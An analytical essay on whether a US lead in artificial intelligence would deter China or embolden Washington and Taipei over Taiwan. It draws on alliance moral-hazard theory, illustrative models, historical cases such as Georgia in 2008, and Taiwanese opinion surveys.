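# Whether a US lead in artificial intelligence would embolden Washington or Taipei over Taiwan

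## Taiwan's status, the US commitment and the argument in five steps

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people that the People's Republic of China (PRC) claims as its own territory. The United States sells Taiwan weapons, but its policy is not to say whether it would fight for the island. Some American strategists expect a clear US lead in artificial intelligence (AI) to discourage China from attacking. The lead could instead cause emboldenment, a greater willingness to take risks that comes from new strength or protection. Confident in the lead, Washington or Taipei might expand arms transfers, change Taiwan's formal status or push harder in a crisis, and so bring on a war.

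### Self-rule without recognition

The dispute is left over from the Chinese civil war. The Qing Empire ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895, and after Japan's defeat in 1945 the Republic of China (ROC), which then governed the mainland, took control of the island. In 1949 the Communist Party won the civil war and founded the PRC, and the ROC government retreated to Taiwan, where it remains. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, reports that the government ended decades of martial law in 1987 and that Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996. Since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully three times between the two main parties, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) and the Kuomintang (KMT).

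Taiwan runs its own affairs but lacks general recognition as a state. De jure independence would mean a formal legal separation from China, beyond the self-rule Taiwan already has. The distinction depends partly on wording, and Taiwan's politicians choose their words carefully. President Lai Ching-te of the DPP, in office since May 2024, asserts that Taiwan is a sovereign country. The KMT prefers engagement with Beijing and is open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland.

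Beijing seems to care most about the distinction between autonomy and formal independence. The political scientist Templeman, in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, points out that the Communist Party has held power for 75 years without controlling the island, and has prospered since 1979 partly because it left Taiwan alone. He does not regard Taiwan's present autonomy as a cause for war, but he thinks a formal declaration of independence would be one if other states widely recognized it, because it would end the prospect of unification on which the party has staked its legitimacy.

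### What Washington has promised

For three decades after 1949 the United States recognized the ROC as the government of all China. On January 1, 1979 it switched recognition to the PRC, and it let its defense treaty with Taipei lapse a year later. It accepted the PRC as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) stresses that this is short of endorsing the position. Under this one-China policy, Washington takes no position on who has sovereignty over the island. Beijing's one-China principle is the stronger claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China and the PRC is China's only lawful government.

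The *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979) restored part of what the lapsed treaty had provided. It makes it US policy to give Taiwan "arms of a defensive character", to regard any attempt to settle the island's future by force, boycott or embargo as a matter "of grave concern", and to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against Taiwan. The Act does not commit the United States to using that capacity. If a danger arises, the President must inform Congress promptly, and the two then decide by constitutional processes on "appropriate action", which could be war or something well short of it.

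The Act is firmer on weapons. Under it, the United States "will make available" what Taiwan needs for a sufficient self-defense, and the President and Congress are to judge the amount solely by Taiwan's needs. Three years later, the Reagan administration told Beijing in a joint communiqué that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. It also privately gave Taipei the Six Assurances, which included that Washington had set no date for ending the sales and had not agreed to consult Beijing about them beforehand. Beijing and Taipei can therefore each cite an American text to support their view of any large sale.

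The US practice of not saying whether it would fight for Taiwan is known as strategic ambiguity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* says that presidents have kept to it for decades, and that the Taiwan Relations Act does not oblige them to come to Taiwan's defense. Whether an explicit promise would work better has long been disputed. Ambiguity suits dual deterrence, which means discouraging both Beijing from attacking and Taipei from changing its status. Chinese leaders have a reason to hold back if they think the United States might well intervene, and so do Taiwanese leaders if they cannot be sure that it would, especially in a war they had provoked.

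The United States acted on this idea before it had a name. When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. Stares and Sacks write in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last* that the fleet was there to stop both Mao Zedong from invading Taiwan and the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, from using the moment to attack the mainland.

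Both halves of the policy were visible in 2026. In January the State Department urged Beijing to stop its military pressure on Taiwan and opposed unilateral changes to the status quo. In May President Trump, in Beijing for a summit with Xi Jinping, told Fox News that he was "not looking to have somebody go independent" and did not want to send Americans 9,500 miles to fight. Some observers thought the policy was losing its old balance, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) described it as in flux. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June that nothing had changed.

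Much of the argument since then has been over whether Washington should declare that it *opposes* Taiwan's independence, as Beijing wants. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that, after a further summit in September, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said US policy had not changed. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump said in Shenzhen on November 19 that the United States "does not support" independence. With that wording, Washington can still accept whatever Beijing and Taipei agree on, whereas declaring opposition would side with Beijing by ruling out independence in advance.

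Strategic ambiguity depends on what Beijing and Taipei expect Washington to do, and those expectations can change while the official US wording stays the same. If Taipei came to believe that AI would let the United States win quickly and with few losses, it might conclude that Washington was certain to intervene. Uncertainty about US intervention would then no longer restrain Taipei, which could be emboldened without a new US promise.

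### Beijing's conditions for force

China has put its conditions for using force into a statute, the National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005). The legislature adopted it while Chen Shui-bian of the DPP was Taiwan's president, after he had declared that there was one country on each side of the strait. Most of the law is about trade, exchanges and negotiation. Article 8 provides for "non-peaceful means" in any of three cases:

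- "Taiwan independence" forces bring about, under any name or by any means, the fact of Taiwan's secession from China;
- major incidents occur that would entail Taiwan's secession;
- the possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted.

The law authorizes force in these cases but does not require it. The Chinese text uses the verb 得, which in a statute means "may", although the English translation says "shall". The law leaves the decision to the State Council, which is China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A Chinese leadership that judged itself too weak to win could wait without breaking its own law.

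The text also draws no clear line for anyone else, so it is hard to say beforehand which moves are safe. A declaration of independence would plainly meet the condition about secession. But the text does not define "major incidents", and an act by Washington might count as one. Beijing alone judges whether peaceful reunification has become impossible, and it could decide so without any dramatic step by Taiwan. Templeman thinks Beijing would see even a formal US guarantee to defend the island as permanently closing every path to unification, and that the guarantee would probably set off the reaction it was meant to prevent.

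### Where the AI lead stands

An AI lead is one country's advantage over another in the most capable AI systems and in their use, including military use. In December 2026 the United States leads in the systems themselves. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. The gap has not grown much since 2025, when *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) described a narrow American lead, with Chinese laboratories trailing by a few months.

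A country can lead in AI models without leading in fielded military power, meaning equipment that units have and know how to use. Someone has to build a model into a targeting system or planning tool, test the result, buy it in quantity and train people on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. Writers at the Hoover Institution warn Washington against "gambling on a force transformation that may not arrive in time to matter", and want more submarines, hardened bases and munitions in the meantime.

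A country can lead in AI research and still field the resulting military equipment later than its rival. If American laboratories reached a capability six months before Chinese ones, but US forces needed 36 months to turn it into working equipment and the Chinese military needed 24, China would field it six months before the United States and gain the lead in the strait. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the two militaries can say what the real delays are, but the scenario is plausible. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick observed that China seemed to be concentrating on applications such as robotics, and that its military was working AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and battlefield simulation. Cyber operations are the most likely exception to the delay, because they require little hardware beyond what runs the model.

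Stares and Sacks conclude that neither China nor the United States has a decisive overall military advantage that it could turn into a quick victory. They add that China can now threaten the American bases and forces that Taiwan's defense would depend on. A ranking of AI models leaves out most of what would decide a war in the strait, so one cannot infer from it that the United States would win.

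The lead also depends on Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the advanced chips that train and run the leading models. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it unlikely that the United States could do without them before 2030. A war over the island would damage the advantage that had made one side confident. This gives the United States a reason for caution, which grows stronger as the lead becomes more valuable.

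### The case that a lead deters

The argument that a US lead would embolden Washington or Taipei is an objection to the claim that military superiority prevents war. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, calls for the United States to restore its military-technological superiority in order to "undermine our adversaries' considerable military advancements and thwart their theories of victory". A theory of victory is an account of how one's own side would win. On this view, Chinese leaders would leave Taiwan alone if they no longer had a believable one.

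Two essays from 2024 made larger claims for AI. In one, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente", which a critic in Current Affairs describes as a strategic alliance of democracies. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects this strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* as contrary to American security interests, and reports that the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, uses the same word. The second essay is Leopold Aschenbrenner's "The Free World Must Prevail". Rendall and colleagues place him among writers who think the first country to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the world. They also cite him on the possibility that such a system could neutralize an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defense that lets nothing through.

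If that were right, a Chinese attack on Taiwan would be hopeless, and an American government that wanted peace could insist on it. The argument has real force, because governments are less tempted to attack when their prospects are poor. But it depends on the assumption that the stronger side wants only to keep things as they are. Amodei does not seem to assume this in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its institutions are mature enough to wield it.

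### The reverse argument

The argument that a lead would bring on war rather than prevent it has five premises:

1. An AI lead raises confidence in Washington or Taipei.
2. That confidence changes conduct.
3. The changed conduct takes the form of bolder arms transfers, changes in Taiwan's status or brinkmanship.
4. Beijing answers such moves with force even though it is behind.
5. The risk of war that this adds is greater than the risk that the lead removes.

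None of these premises is obvious. A government sure of its strength may feel no need to prove it, in which case confidence would not change its behavior. Taipei could also rely on American AI and spend less on its own defense, which would be dangerous but not provocative. Because each premise builds on the ones before it, doubts accumulate. A reader who gives each of the first four a 70 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 24 percent.

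Arms transfers are one of three kinds of move in the argument. A transfer is bolder when it exceeds earlier practice in size or in the reach of the weapons. The $11 billion package that the Trump administration announced in December 2025 was bolder in size, as the largest ever by value, though nothing links it to AI. A $14 billion follow-on package was still waiting for the president's approval in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

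A status change alters what Taiwan formally is, or what another government formally recognizes it as. H.Con.Res. 8, a resolution before the US Congress, would call on the President to abandon the one-China policy and recognize Taiwan as an independent country. It would only express Congress's opinion, but a president who followed it would overturn the terms on which Washington and Beijing have dealt with each other since 1979.

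Brinkmanship means raising the danger of war in a crisis so that the other side backs down first. If Chinese ships blockaded Taiwan and an American president ordered the US Navy to escort merchant ships through, Beijing would have to choose between firing on American warships and giving way. The order makes sense to a president who is confident that Beijing will give way.

Few writers have made this argument about AI directly. Rendall and colleagues come closest. They argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may reach different views of the military balance and go to war with each expecting to win. They think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Their work supports the premise about confidence, but it concerns rivals in general and barely covers how a protector and its partner affect each other. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick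 also write about AI and Taiwan, but in their scenario Beijing attacks to cut off the chips because it fears the American lead is about to become permanent. Templeman, like Stares and Sacks, supplies parts of the argument that don't involve AI, chiefly on what Beijing would regard as a reason to fight.

A little arithmetic helps separate the fear that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe from emboldenment. Let *u* be the chance in a given year that Beijing attacks without a new provocation, *m* the chance that Washington or Taipei makes a bold move, and *f* the chance that Beijing answers such a move with force. The yearly risk of war is then roughly *u* + *m* × *f*. If the values without an AI lead are 2 percent, 5 percent and 20 percent, all of them invented, the total is 3 percent.

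Suppose the lead deters as its advocates hope, so that *u* falls to 1 percent and *f* to 15 percent. For the total to rise above 3 percent, *m* would have to exceed 13 percent. Bold moves would therefore have to become more than two and a half times as frequent before emboldenment outweighed deterrence, which is demanding but not absurd. If fear in Beijing instead pushes *u* up to 2.5 percent, the total reaches 3.25 percent with *f* at 15 percent and *m* still at 5. In that case the lead has made war more likely even though nobody in Washington or Taipei has become bolder. Evidence that American AI alarms China therefore counts against the deterrence claim, but it is not evidence of emboldenment.

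## Moral hazard: how protection can make a weaker partner take risks

A driver with full insurance has less reason to park carefully, because the insurer will pay for most of a dent. Economists call this moral hazard: people take more risks, or fewer precautions, when someone else would bear part of any loss. The driver need not be dishonest or even aware of the change. Insurers respond by requiring deductibles, which make customers pay the first part of any loss, and by charging more to customers who make many claims.

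Alliances work in a similar way, and some closely resemble insurance. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, in *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, cite a treaty of 1656 in which Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses in case of attack, and France promised Brandenburg 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery. A state with such a treaty can take a harder line in a quarrel with its neighbors, because it would lose less in a war. The stronger state, which gives the protection, is called the patron, and the weaker state, which receives it, is called the client.

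In 1984, the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that allies fear both abandonment, in which the partner does not come when needed, and entrapment, in which the partner drags them into a war. Easing one fear tends to increase the other. In *Dangerous allies?*, a study of whether the Baltic states might pull the United States into a war with Russia, Banka (2025) adds that patrons worry mostly about entrapment and clients mostly about abandonment. If Washington promised firmly to defend Taiwan, Taipei would worry less about abandonment and Washington would have more reason to worry about entrapment.

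Patrons know that protection can encourage a client to take risks, and they write their promises accordingly. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson (2012) examined the 259 alliances that states formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally. Only 74 promised to defend the ally no matter what. Another 139 promised help only if an outsider started the war, and 46 left it open whether the members had to fight at all. One would expect nearly all of these promises to be firm if patrons cared only about deterring the enemy. Benson argues that a patron must also consider how its promise affects the client. Uncertainty about rescue leaves the client with part of the risk, as an insurance deductible does, which gives it a reason to be careful.

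Taiwan is one of his main examples. In 1954 Mao's forces began shelling Quemoy, an island a few miles off the mainland that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held. The Eisenhower administration signed a treaty to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but left coverage of other territories to "mutual agreement". The Nationalists used the offshore islands for skirmishing with the mainland, and Washington would have struggled to tell who had started a fight there. If the American promise had been firm, Chiang could have provoked a fight and called in the Americans. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the policy "deterrence by uncertainty". The treaty has since lapsed, and the US policy of strategic ambiguity now applies to Taiwan itself.

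### Entrapment, entanglement and free-riding

Moral hazard is a protected client's incentive to take risks. Entrapment, one possible result, occurs when the patron's commitment emboldens the client, the client's risk-taking causes a war, and the patron fights in it. A client can therefore act recklessly without entrapping its patron, either because its adversary backs down or because the patron stays out of the war. Many studies of the subject count wars that the patron joined, a measure that misses both outcomes.

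Entanglement is broader than entrapment. It covers any case in which a commitment, or concern for reputation, draws a state into a conflict, whether or not the client was reckless. Banka quotes the political scientist Michael Beckley's example of entanglement without entrapment, in which Taiwan makes no move toward independence, China attacks anyway and the United States fights to uphold the Taiwan Relations Act. An AI lead might well make Washington more willing to fight in that situation, but this would not show that anyone in Taipei had become bolder.

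Free-riding means spending less on one's own defense because the patron will make up the difference. An economist would also call this moral hazard, as when a homeowner skips the smoke alarm because the house is insured. Brands and Feaver (2017), in *What Are America's Alliances Good For?*, describe it as the opposite of "reckless driving", the common name for an ally's provocations under American protection. They report that in 2011 the United States spent about 4.5 percent of its national income on defense, against 1.6 percent for its European allies and roughly 1 percent for Japan. Free-riding can discourage reckless driving. If Taiwan came to rely on American AI and let its stockpiles run down, provoking Beijing would become less attractive because Taiwan would lose more in any war the Americans sat out.

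A weaker partner may also provoke a war because it does not feel protected. In 1853 Ottoman ministers knew that their army could not beat Russia alone, and they doubted that Britain would fight over the issue at stake. They deliberately escalated to war in stages to draw Britain in, and Britain ended up fighting beside them in the Crimea. This was not moral hazard, because they did not assume that Britain would rescue them. A Taiwanese government that doubted American help might be tempted to draw the United States into a war in the same way, and a US lead in AI that made help look more likely would reduce that temptation.

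### How an AI lead could insure Taiwan without a promise

Taipei's expectation of American help depends partly on how much the United States would lose by helping. A simple model shows how much an AI lead could raise that expectation.

Suppose Washington will fight if saving Taiwan is worth more to it than what it would lose in the war. If Washington values saving Taiwan at 50, and Taipei thinks American losses are equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100, Taipei expects help with a probability of 50 percent. Now suppose American AI finds targets faster and lets drones replace crews in dangerous work, which cuts every possible loss by three eighths. The losses now range from 0 to 62.5, and the chance that they are below 50 rises to 80 percent, even though Washington has promised nothing and values Taiwan as much as before.

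An insurer that extended a customer's cover would raise the premium or add conditions. US protection of Taiwan, by contrast, grows as a by-product of what AI companies build and what the Pentagon buys, and nobody negotiates with Taipei about it. Washington could try to compensate by expressing more doubt about whether it would defend Taiwan, but Beijing would hear that doubt too. *The Patron's Dilemma* (Mehta, 2023) describes the same problem for nuclear umbrellas, which are promises to protect an ally with one's own nuclear weapons. The mechanisms that make such a promise deter an enemy also raise the risk of moral hazard, and reducing that risk requires some uncertainty about the promise.

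The argument assumes Taipei believes that an AI lead would mean the United States loses less in a war. Taipei might doubt this, given the threat to American bases and the time it takes to turn a lead in AI models into military equipment. The United States might also come to value Taiwan less. If it learned to make its own advanced chips, the value of saving Taiwan could drop from 50 to about 31, and the chance of American help would return to 50 percent even with the lower losses.

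### Taiwan's large deductible

The main objection to this argument is that Taiwan would be the battlefield. An ally's help may decide who wins, but it can't bring back the people, ports and power stations that a war would destroy. Like someone whose insurance has a very large deductible, Taiwan would bear much of the loss itself, so Taipei would have good reason to avoid a war however likely American intervention became.

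Small states next to a hostile great power do seem to act cautiously. Critics have accused the Baltic states of provoking Russia while under NATO's protection, so Banka examined the episodes where such provocation should have been visible. When an armed Russian fighter jet crashed in Lithuania in 2005, the government first called it a deliberate provocation. Within about a week it softened its language, and it later released the pilot and accepted that the crash was an accident. Russian agents kidnapped an Estonian intelligence officer on Estonian soil two days after President Obama promised in Tallinn to defend every ally. Estonia negotiated quietly and got him back in a prisoner exchange. Both countries had a treaty guarantee, which Taiwan lacks.

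But the Baltic states also had little to gain from a provocation. Other countries already recognize them, and they have no notable territorial dispute with Russia. Taiwan lacks recognition, which some of its politicians want. Beckley, whom Banka cites, thinks the riskiest allies are those strong enough to start a war but too weak to finish it alone, which would describe Taiwan fairly well.

Numbers make it easier to see how much the objection is worth. Let some step toward formal statehood be worth 10 to the government in Taipei. A war costs Taiwan 40 if the United States defends it and 100 if it does not. If *a* is the chance that Beijing attacks after the step and *q* the chance that Washington then helps, Taipei's expected loss is

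*a* × [*q* × 40 + (1 − *q*) × 100].

Without an AI lead, let *a* be 30 percent and *q* 50 percent. The average loss from a war is then 70, and the expected loss is 30 percent of that, or 21. This is more than the step is worth, so Taipei holds back. With a lead, let *a* fall to 15 percent and *q* rise to 80 percent. The average loss from a war falls to 52 and the expected loss to 7.8, so Taipei takes the step. These values are invented, but changing them one at a time shows how each affects Taipei's choice.

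| Chance of attack after the step | Chance of US help | Expected loss | Taipei's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 21 | holds back |
| 30% | 80% | 15.6 | holds back |
| 30% | 100% | 12 | holds back |
| 15% | 50% | 10.5 | holds back, narrowly |
| 15% | 80% | 7.8 | acts |

At a 30 percent chance of attack, Taipei holds back even if it is certain of rescue. The objection is therefore right that better insurance alone will not embolden a government that expects to be invaded. Taipei must also believe that the US lead has made Beijing less likely to attack, and much of its new boldness then comes from that belief. Insurance still has some effect. When the chance of help rises from 50 to 80 percent, the highest chance of attack that Taipei can accept rises from about 14 to about 19 percent.

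The step also exposes the United States to a loss that Taipei does not count. If fighting for Taiwan would mean a loss of 30 for the United States on the same scale, its expected loss is 15 percent of 80 percent of 30, or 3.6. Taipei's net gain is only 2.2, so the two partners together are worse off by 1.4. Taipei still takes the step because the United States bears part of the expected loss.

The effect on the risk of war is much larger. Suppose the chance of a Chinese attack in a given year, with no step by Taipei, was 3 percent before the lead and is 1 percent after it. If Taipei holds back, the lead has made everyone safer. If Taipei acts, the 15 percent chance of an attack in response raises the total to about 16 percent. The lead would lower the total that year only if the chance of an attack in response were below about 2 percent. People who expect the lead to bring overwhelming superiority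 may think it would be, since China might not attack, whatever Taipei did, if it had no hope of winning.

The example exaggerates the danger in two ways. First, it assumes the lead makes Taipei certain to take a step it would otherwise certainly avoid, when a real government might only become more inclined to take it. With the other numbers unchanged, the lead still reduces the risk as long as the chance that Taipei takes the step stays below about 13 percent. Second, the example covers only one year. If the step is dangerous only once and the lead keeps the background risk at 1 percent afterwards, then after about eight years the cumulative risk falls below what it would have been without the lead, though eight years is a long time to hold a lead in AI.

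### When a client's readiness to fight keeps the peace

A bolder client can also prevent a war. Benson and colleagues model a challenger deciding whether to threaten a smaller state, which would then either give up what is in dispute or fight. An ally has promised the smaller state a certain amount of aid in case of war, and everyone believes the promise. The aid makes fighting more attractive, so the smaller state will fight in some cases where it would otherwise have given in. This is moral hazard, but the challenger can anticipate it and may therefore decide not to make the threat.

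In this example, again with invented numbers, the target loses 0.6 by giving in. The challenger has a 40 percent chance of winning a war. Victory is worth 1 to it and fighting costs it 0.5, so on average a war leaves it 0.1 worse off. The target's own cost of war could be anything from 0 to 1, and only the target knows it. The target fights when that cost is less than 0.2 plus the aid, where 0.2 is the 0.6 it would lose by giving in minus the 0.4 it expects to lose from possible defeat.

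Without aid, the target fights in 20 percent of crises. The challenger gains 0.46 on average from a threat, so it makes one. With aid of 0.7, the target would fight in 90 percent of crises and the challenger would lose 0.03 on average from a threat, so it makes none. The target then has no need to fight, and the ally does not have to provide the aid. The target's greater willingness to fight has reduced the chance of war in a crisis from 20 percent to zero.

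This result holds only if the challenger expects war to leave it worse off. If fighting cost it only 0.3, it would gain 0.1 on average even from a war and would make the threat whatever the target did. The same aid of 0.7 would then raise the chance of war from 20 to 90 percent. A moderate amount of aid is also dangerous. With aid of 0.3 and the original costs, the target fights in half of all crises, but the challenger still gains on average from making a threat, so the aid makes war more likely without deterring the challenger. In the model, two allies who can both be made safe never agree on so little aid. But Washington does not choose the size of its AI lead in a negotiation with Taipei, and a modest lead could fall in that range.

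AI would probably change who was likely to win a war, not only how its costs were shared. Benson and colleagues cover this in an extension of the model. If aid lowers the challenger's chance of victory, a war it would have gained from can become one that would leave it worse off. In the example where war has low costs, cutting that chance from 40 percent to below 30 would be enough, provided the target was then sufficiently likely to resist. This is probably the best theoretical argument that an AI lead protects Taiwan.

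The model covers only some kinds of boldness, because the challenger moves first and the client only decides whether to resist. It would apply if Taiwan refused to yield to a blockade, but not if Taiwan declared independence, since the client would then be the one upsetting the status quo. Benson and colleagues also take up a complaint by the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus that writers who blame wars on moral hazard often fail to explain why the adversary did not back down when it faced a bolder opponent. Anyone who thinks a US lead in AI would cause a war over Taiwan needs to explain why Beijing would fight a stronger enemy.

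### Wars and concessions since 1945

Adversaries of protected clients often seem to back down. In *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, Narang and Mehta (2019) used data on how states behaved in crises from 1950 to 2000 to test whether clients under a nuclear umbrella started and escalated more conflicts. They found no evidence that an umbrella raised the risk of war, or even of lesser clashes in which both sides used violence. However, opposing states offered protected clients larger concessions, apparently to avoid a damaging fight. They conclude that the moral hazard is real, but that it changes who gets what and leaves the frequency of war about the same.

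This is fairly reassuring about Taiwan, but a client can demand more without causing a war only if its adversary is willing to concede something. States can compromise over fishing grounds or tariffs. Beijing might tolerate more Taiwanese participation in international bodies, but it has tied its legitimacy to eventual unification and can hardly compromise on a declaration of independence. Taiwan also has no formal place under the American nuclear umbrella, so the average effect on protected clients may be a poor guide to Taiwan.

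The evidence from the patron's side is similar. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined all 188 US military disputes since 1948 and found five in which alliance commitments might have driven American involvement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considers even these doubtful, because Washington had other reasons to get involved or kept its support limited. He contrasts them with four cases in which allies stopped the United States from escalating, and seven in which it went back on a commitment, restrained an ally from attacking, or both.

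Five of 188 disputes is under 3 percent, but two of the five concern Taiwan. Two cases are limited evidence, and neither crisis became a war between the United States and China. Still, the average for all American disputes may be a poor guide to Taiwan, because most of them did not involve a client that a great power claims as its own territory.

Beckley's test also concentrates on formal alliances. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, a reply to his study, argues that clients and allies have helped draw the United States into conflicts where no treaty required it to act, including Kosovo, Libya and the Saudi war in Yemen. This matters for Taiwan, which has had no defense treaty with Washington since 1980. But the argument is about entanglement, which can occur without moral hazard. Saudi Arabia received American support for its war, but the expectation of that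 support may not have been why it started the war.

In a RAND Corporation review of the research, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) report that scholars had not identified a single case of US entrapment in war. They found better evidence of entanglement, in which the United States joins a conflict partly out of concern for its reputation or a habit of treating allies' interests as its own. Entanglement helped to draw it into the Korean and Vietnam wars, the fighting in Libya, and two confrontations over Taiwan that never became wars. The researchers call for more study of how common this is.

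The debate recently reopened over Israel. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* reports that some academics, including Jonathan Kirshner and Daryl Press, argue that Israel dragged the United States into a conflict. If they are right, RAND's count of zero may need revising, though one would still need evidence that confidence in American protection made Israel bolder.

### Georgia in 2008

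Georgia's conduct in 2008 is strong evidence that small states next to strong enemies are not always careful. Two of its regions, South Ossetia and Abkhazia, had broken away with Russian support, and President Mikheil Saakashvili wanted them back. He had built close ties with Washington and sent troops to Iraq, and in April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia would one day become a member. On the night of August 7, after days of skirmishing, Georgian forces attacked the South Ossetian capital, Tskhinvali. The Russian army drove them out and advanced into Georgia proper, and later that month Moscow recognized both regions as independent states. The United States sent aid and diplomats but did not fight.

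Several American writers saw moral hazard in this. Cooley and Mitchell (2009) count Washington's support for Saakashvili's government among the flawed principles of its policy toward Georgia. An essay in War on the Rocks describes Georgia's conduct before the war as "arguably" a case of "reckless driving". Paal and Bader (2008) compared Georgia with Taiwan within weeks of the fighting, in *Georgia's Lessons for Taiwan*. Their six lessons include being careful about security commitments and not provoking an antagonist in the hope of rescue.

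If that reading is correct, the objection about the battlefield is weaker than it looks. Georgia was far smaller than its enemy, had no treaty with the United States and was bound to be the battlefield, yet its government took the risk anyway. None of the counts of American entrapment include Georgia, because the United States stayed out of the war. A study that looks only at wars the United States joined will miss every client that took a risk expecting American help and did not get it.

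The evidence about Saakashvili's motives is less clear. His government said it was responding to separatist shelling and Russian troop movements, and American officials have said they warned him against using force. He may have misjudged Russia more than he misjudged the United States. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a leader expected rescue, expected to succeed before anyone could react, or thought waiting would be worse.

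Georgia got little protection, whatever its president believed. Taipei could also overestimate its protection in the example of its choice. Suppose that Taipei, impressed by American AI, puts the chance of help at 80 percent when it is really 20. It calculates an expected loss of 7.8 and takes the step. The true figure is 13.2, so the step is a bad choice even for Taiwan. An AI lead makes this error easy because it raises hopes of rescue without any official statement that Washington could correct. But Taiwanese leaders can study what happened to Georgia, and surveys give some idea of how much the island's voters count on American help.

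### Why reckless clients are scarce in the record

The absence of entrapment from the American record might mean that protection rarely makes clients reckless, or that patrons reject or restrain reckless clients. In a hypothetical group of ten states that want a guarantee, five are cautious and, once protected, would each have a 1 percent chance of provoking a war in the next decade. The other five are reckless and would each have a 20 percent chance. A patron that can tell them apart protects only the cautious ones. A researcher who studied its alliances would find a risk of 1 percent per client and might conclude that guarantees are nearly harmless, even though protecting all ten would have produced an average risk of 10.5 percent.

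Washington has been selective about its allies. Banka uses declassified cables to show that, before the Baltic states joined NATO, American officials pressed them to treat their Russian minorities well, and that in 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to Latvia's prime minister to urge changes to its citizenship law. This screening may partly explain the Baltic states' later caution. According to Priebe and colleagues, when the United States did ally with states it considered risky, it attached conditions to limit the danger. It has also used military and economic aid to restrain partners, sometimes without success.

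There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because states seek protection when they are in danger and patrons tend to protect places they would care about anyway. Brands and Feaver even say that entanglements cause alliances, not the reverse. Protected states should therefore have more crises than others even if protection never emboldened anyone. Narang and Mehta nevertheless found no additional wars, which is somewhat more reassuring than the same result would be if patrons extended protection at random.

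Neither bias is easy to measure, and an AI lead could change the one that has made moral hazard look rare. Washington put loopholes in its promises and restrained its clients because it feared the wars they might start. If officials came to believe that, with AI, such a war would do the United States little harm, they would have less reason to be cautious. They might even tolerate risks whose harm would fall on Taiwan, which is called reverse moral hazard. Past American caution would then be a poor guide to how Washington would handle a bolder Taipei.

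## What Taiwan's voters and leaders do when US support looks stronger

A president of Taiwan would need voters' consent for some steps to change the island's formal status but could take others alone, so both opinion research and the conduct of past presidents help show whether stronger US support would make Taipei bolder. Researchers have tested the effects of American promises, troops and aircraft, but none of these studies tested the effect of an AI lead. Their results apply to an AI lead only if it would change the same beliefs, by making American help look more likely or a Chinese attack less likely.

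### What voters want if war would or would not follow

When pollsters offer the status quo as an answer, most Taiwanese choose it. *Does Taiwan Have the Will to Defend Itself?* (James Lee, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, in which 87.7 percent wanted to keep the status quo at least for the near term and only 5.8 percent wanted to declare independence immediately. But some of those who choose the status quo would prefer independence and hold back because they expect a war, so stronger US support may be able to shift more opinion than these figures suggest.

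Political scientists measure conditional preferences by asking what people would want if a particular consequence did or did not follow. Benson and Niou's *Public Opinion, Foreign Policy, and the Security Balance in the Taiwan Strait* (2005) uses four National Taiwan University surveys of about 1,400 people each. In the 2000 survey, 25 percent chose independence and 53 percent chose the status quo when asked without conditions. But 61 percent agreed that Taiwan should become independent if it could stay at peace with China, and 56 percent agreed that the two sides should unite if their political, economic and social systems became compatible. About a third agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they would accept either outcome on good terms.

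In the same survey, 80 percent of people who were confident of US support did not worry about China's military preparations, compared with only 23 percent of those who lacked that confidence. People who were not worried tended to be keener on independence. Benson and Niou conclude that doubt about US support keeps Taiwanese afraid of China, and that this fear restrains them.

The direct link between confidence in the United States and support for independence is much weaker than this reasoning suggests. In the survey, 34 percent of confident respondents favored independence over any form of unification, against 30 percent of the others. With 594 people in one group and 528 in the other, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. Among people who did not worry about China, 38 percent favored independence whether or not they trusted the United States.

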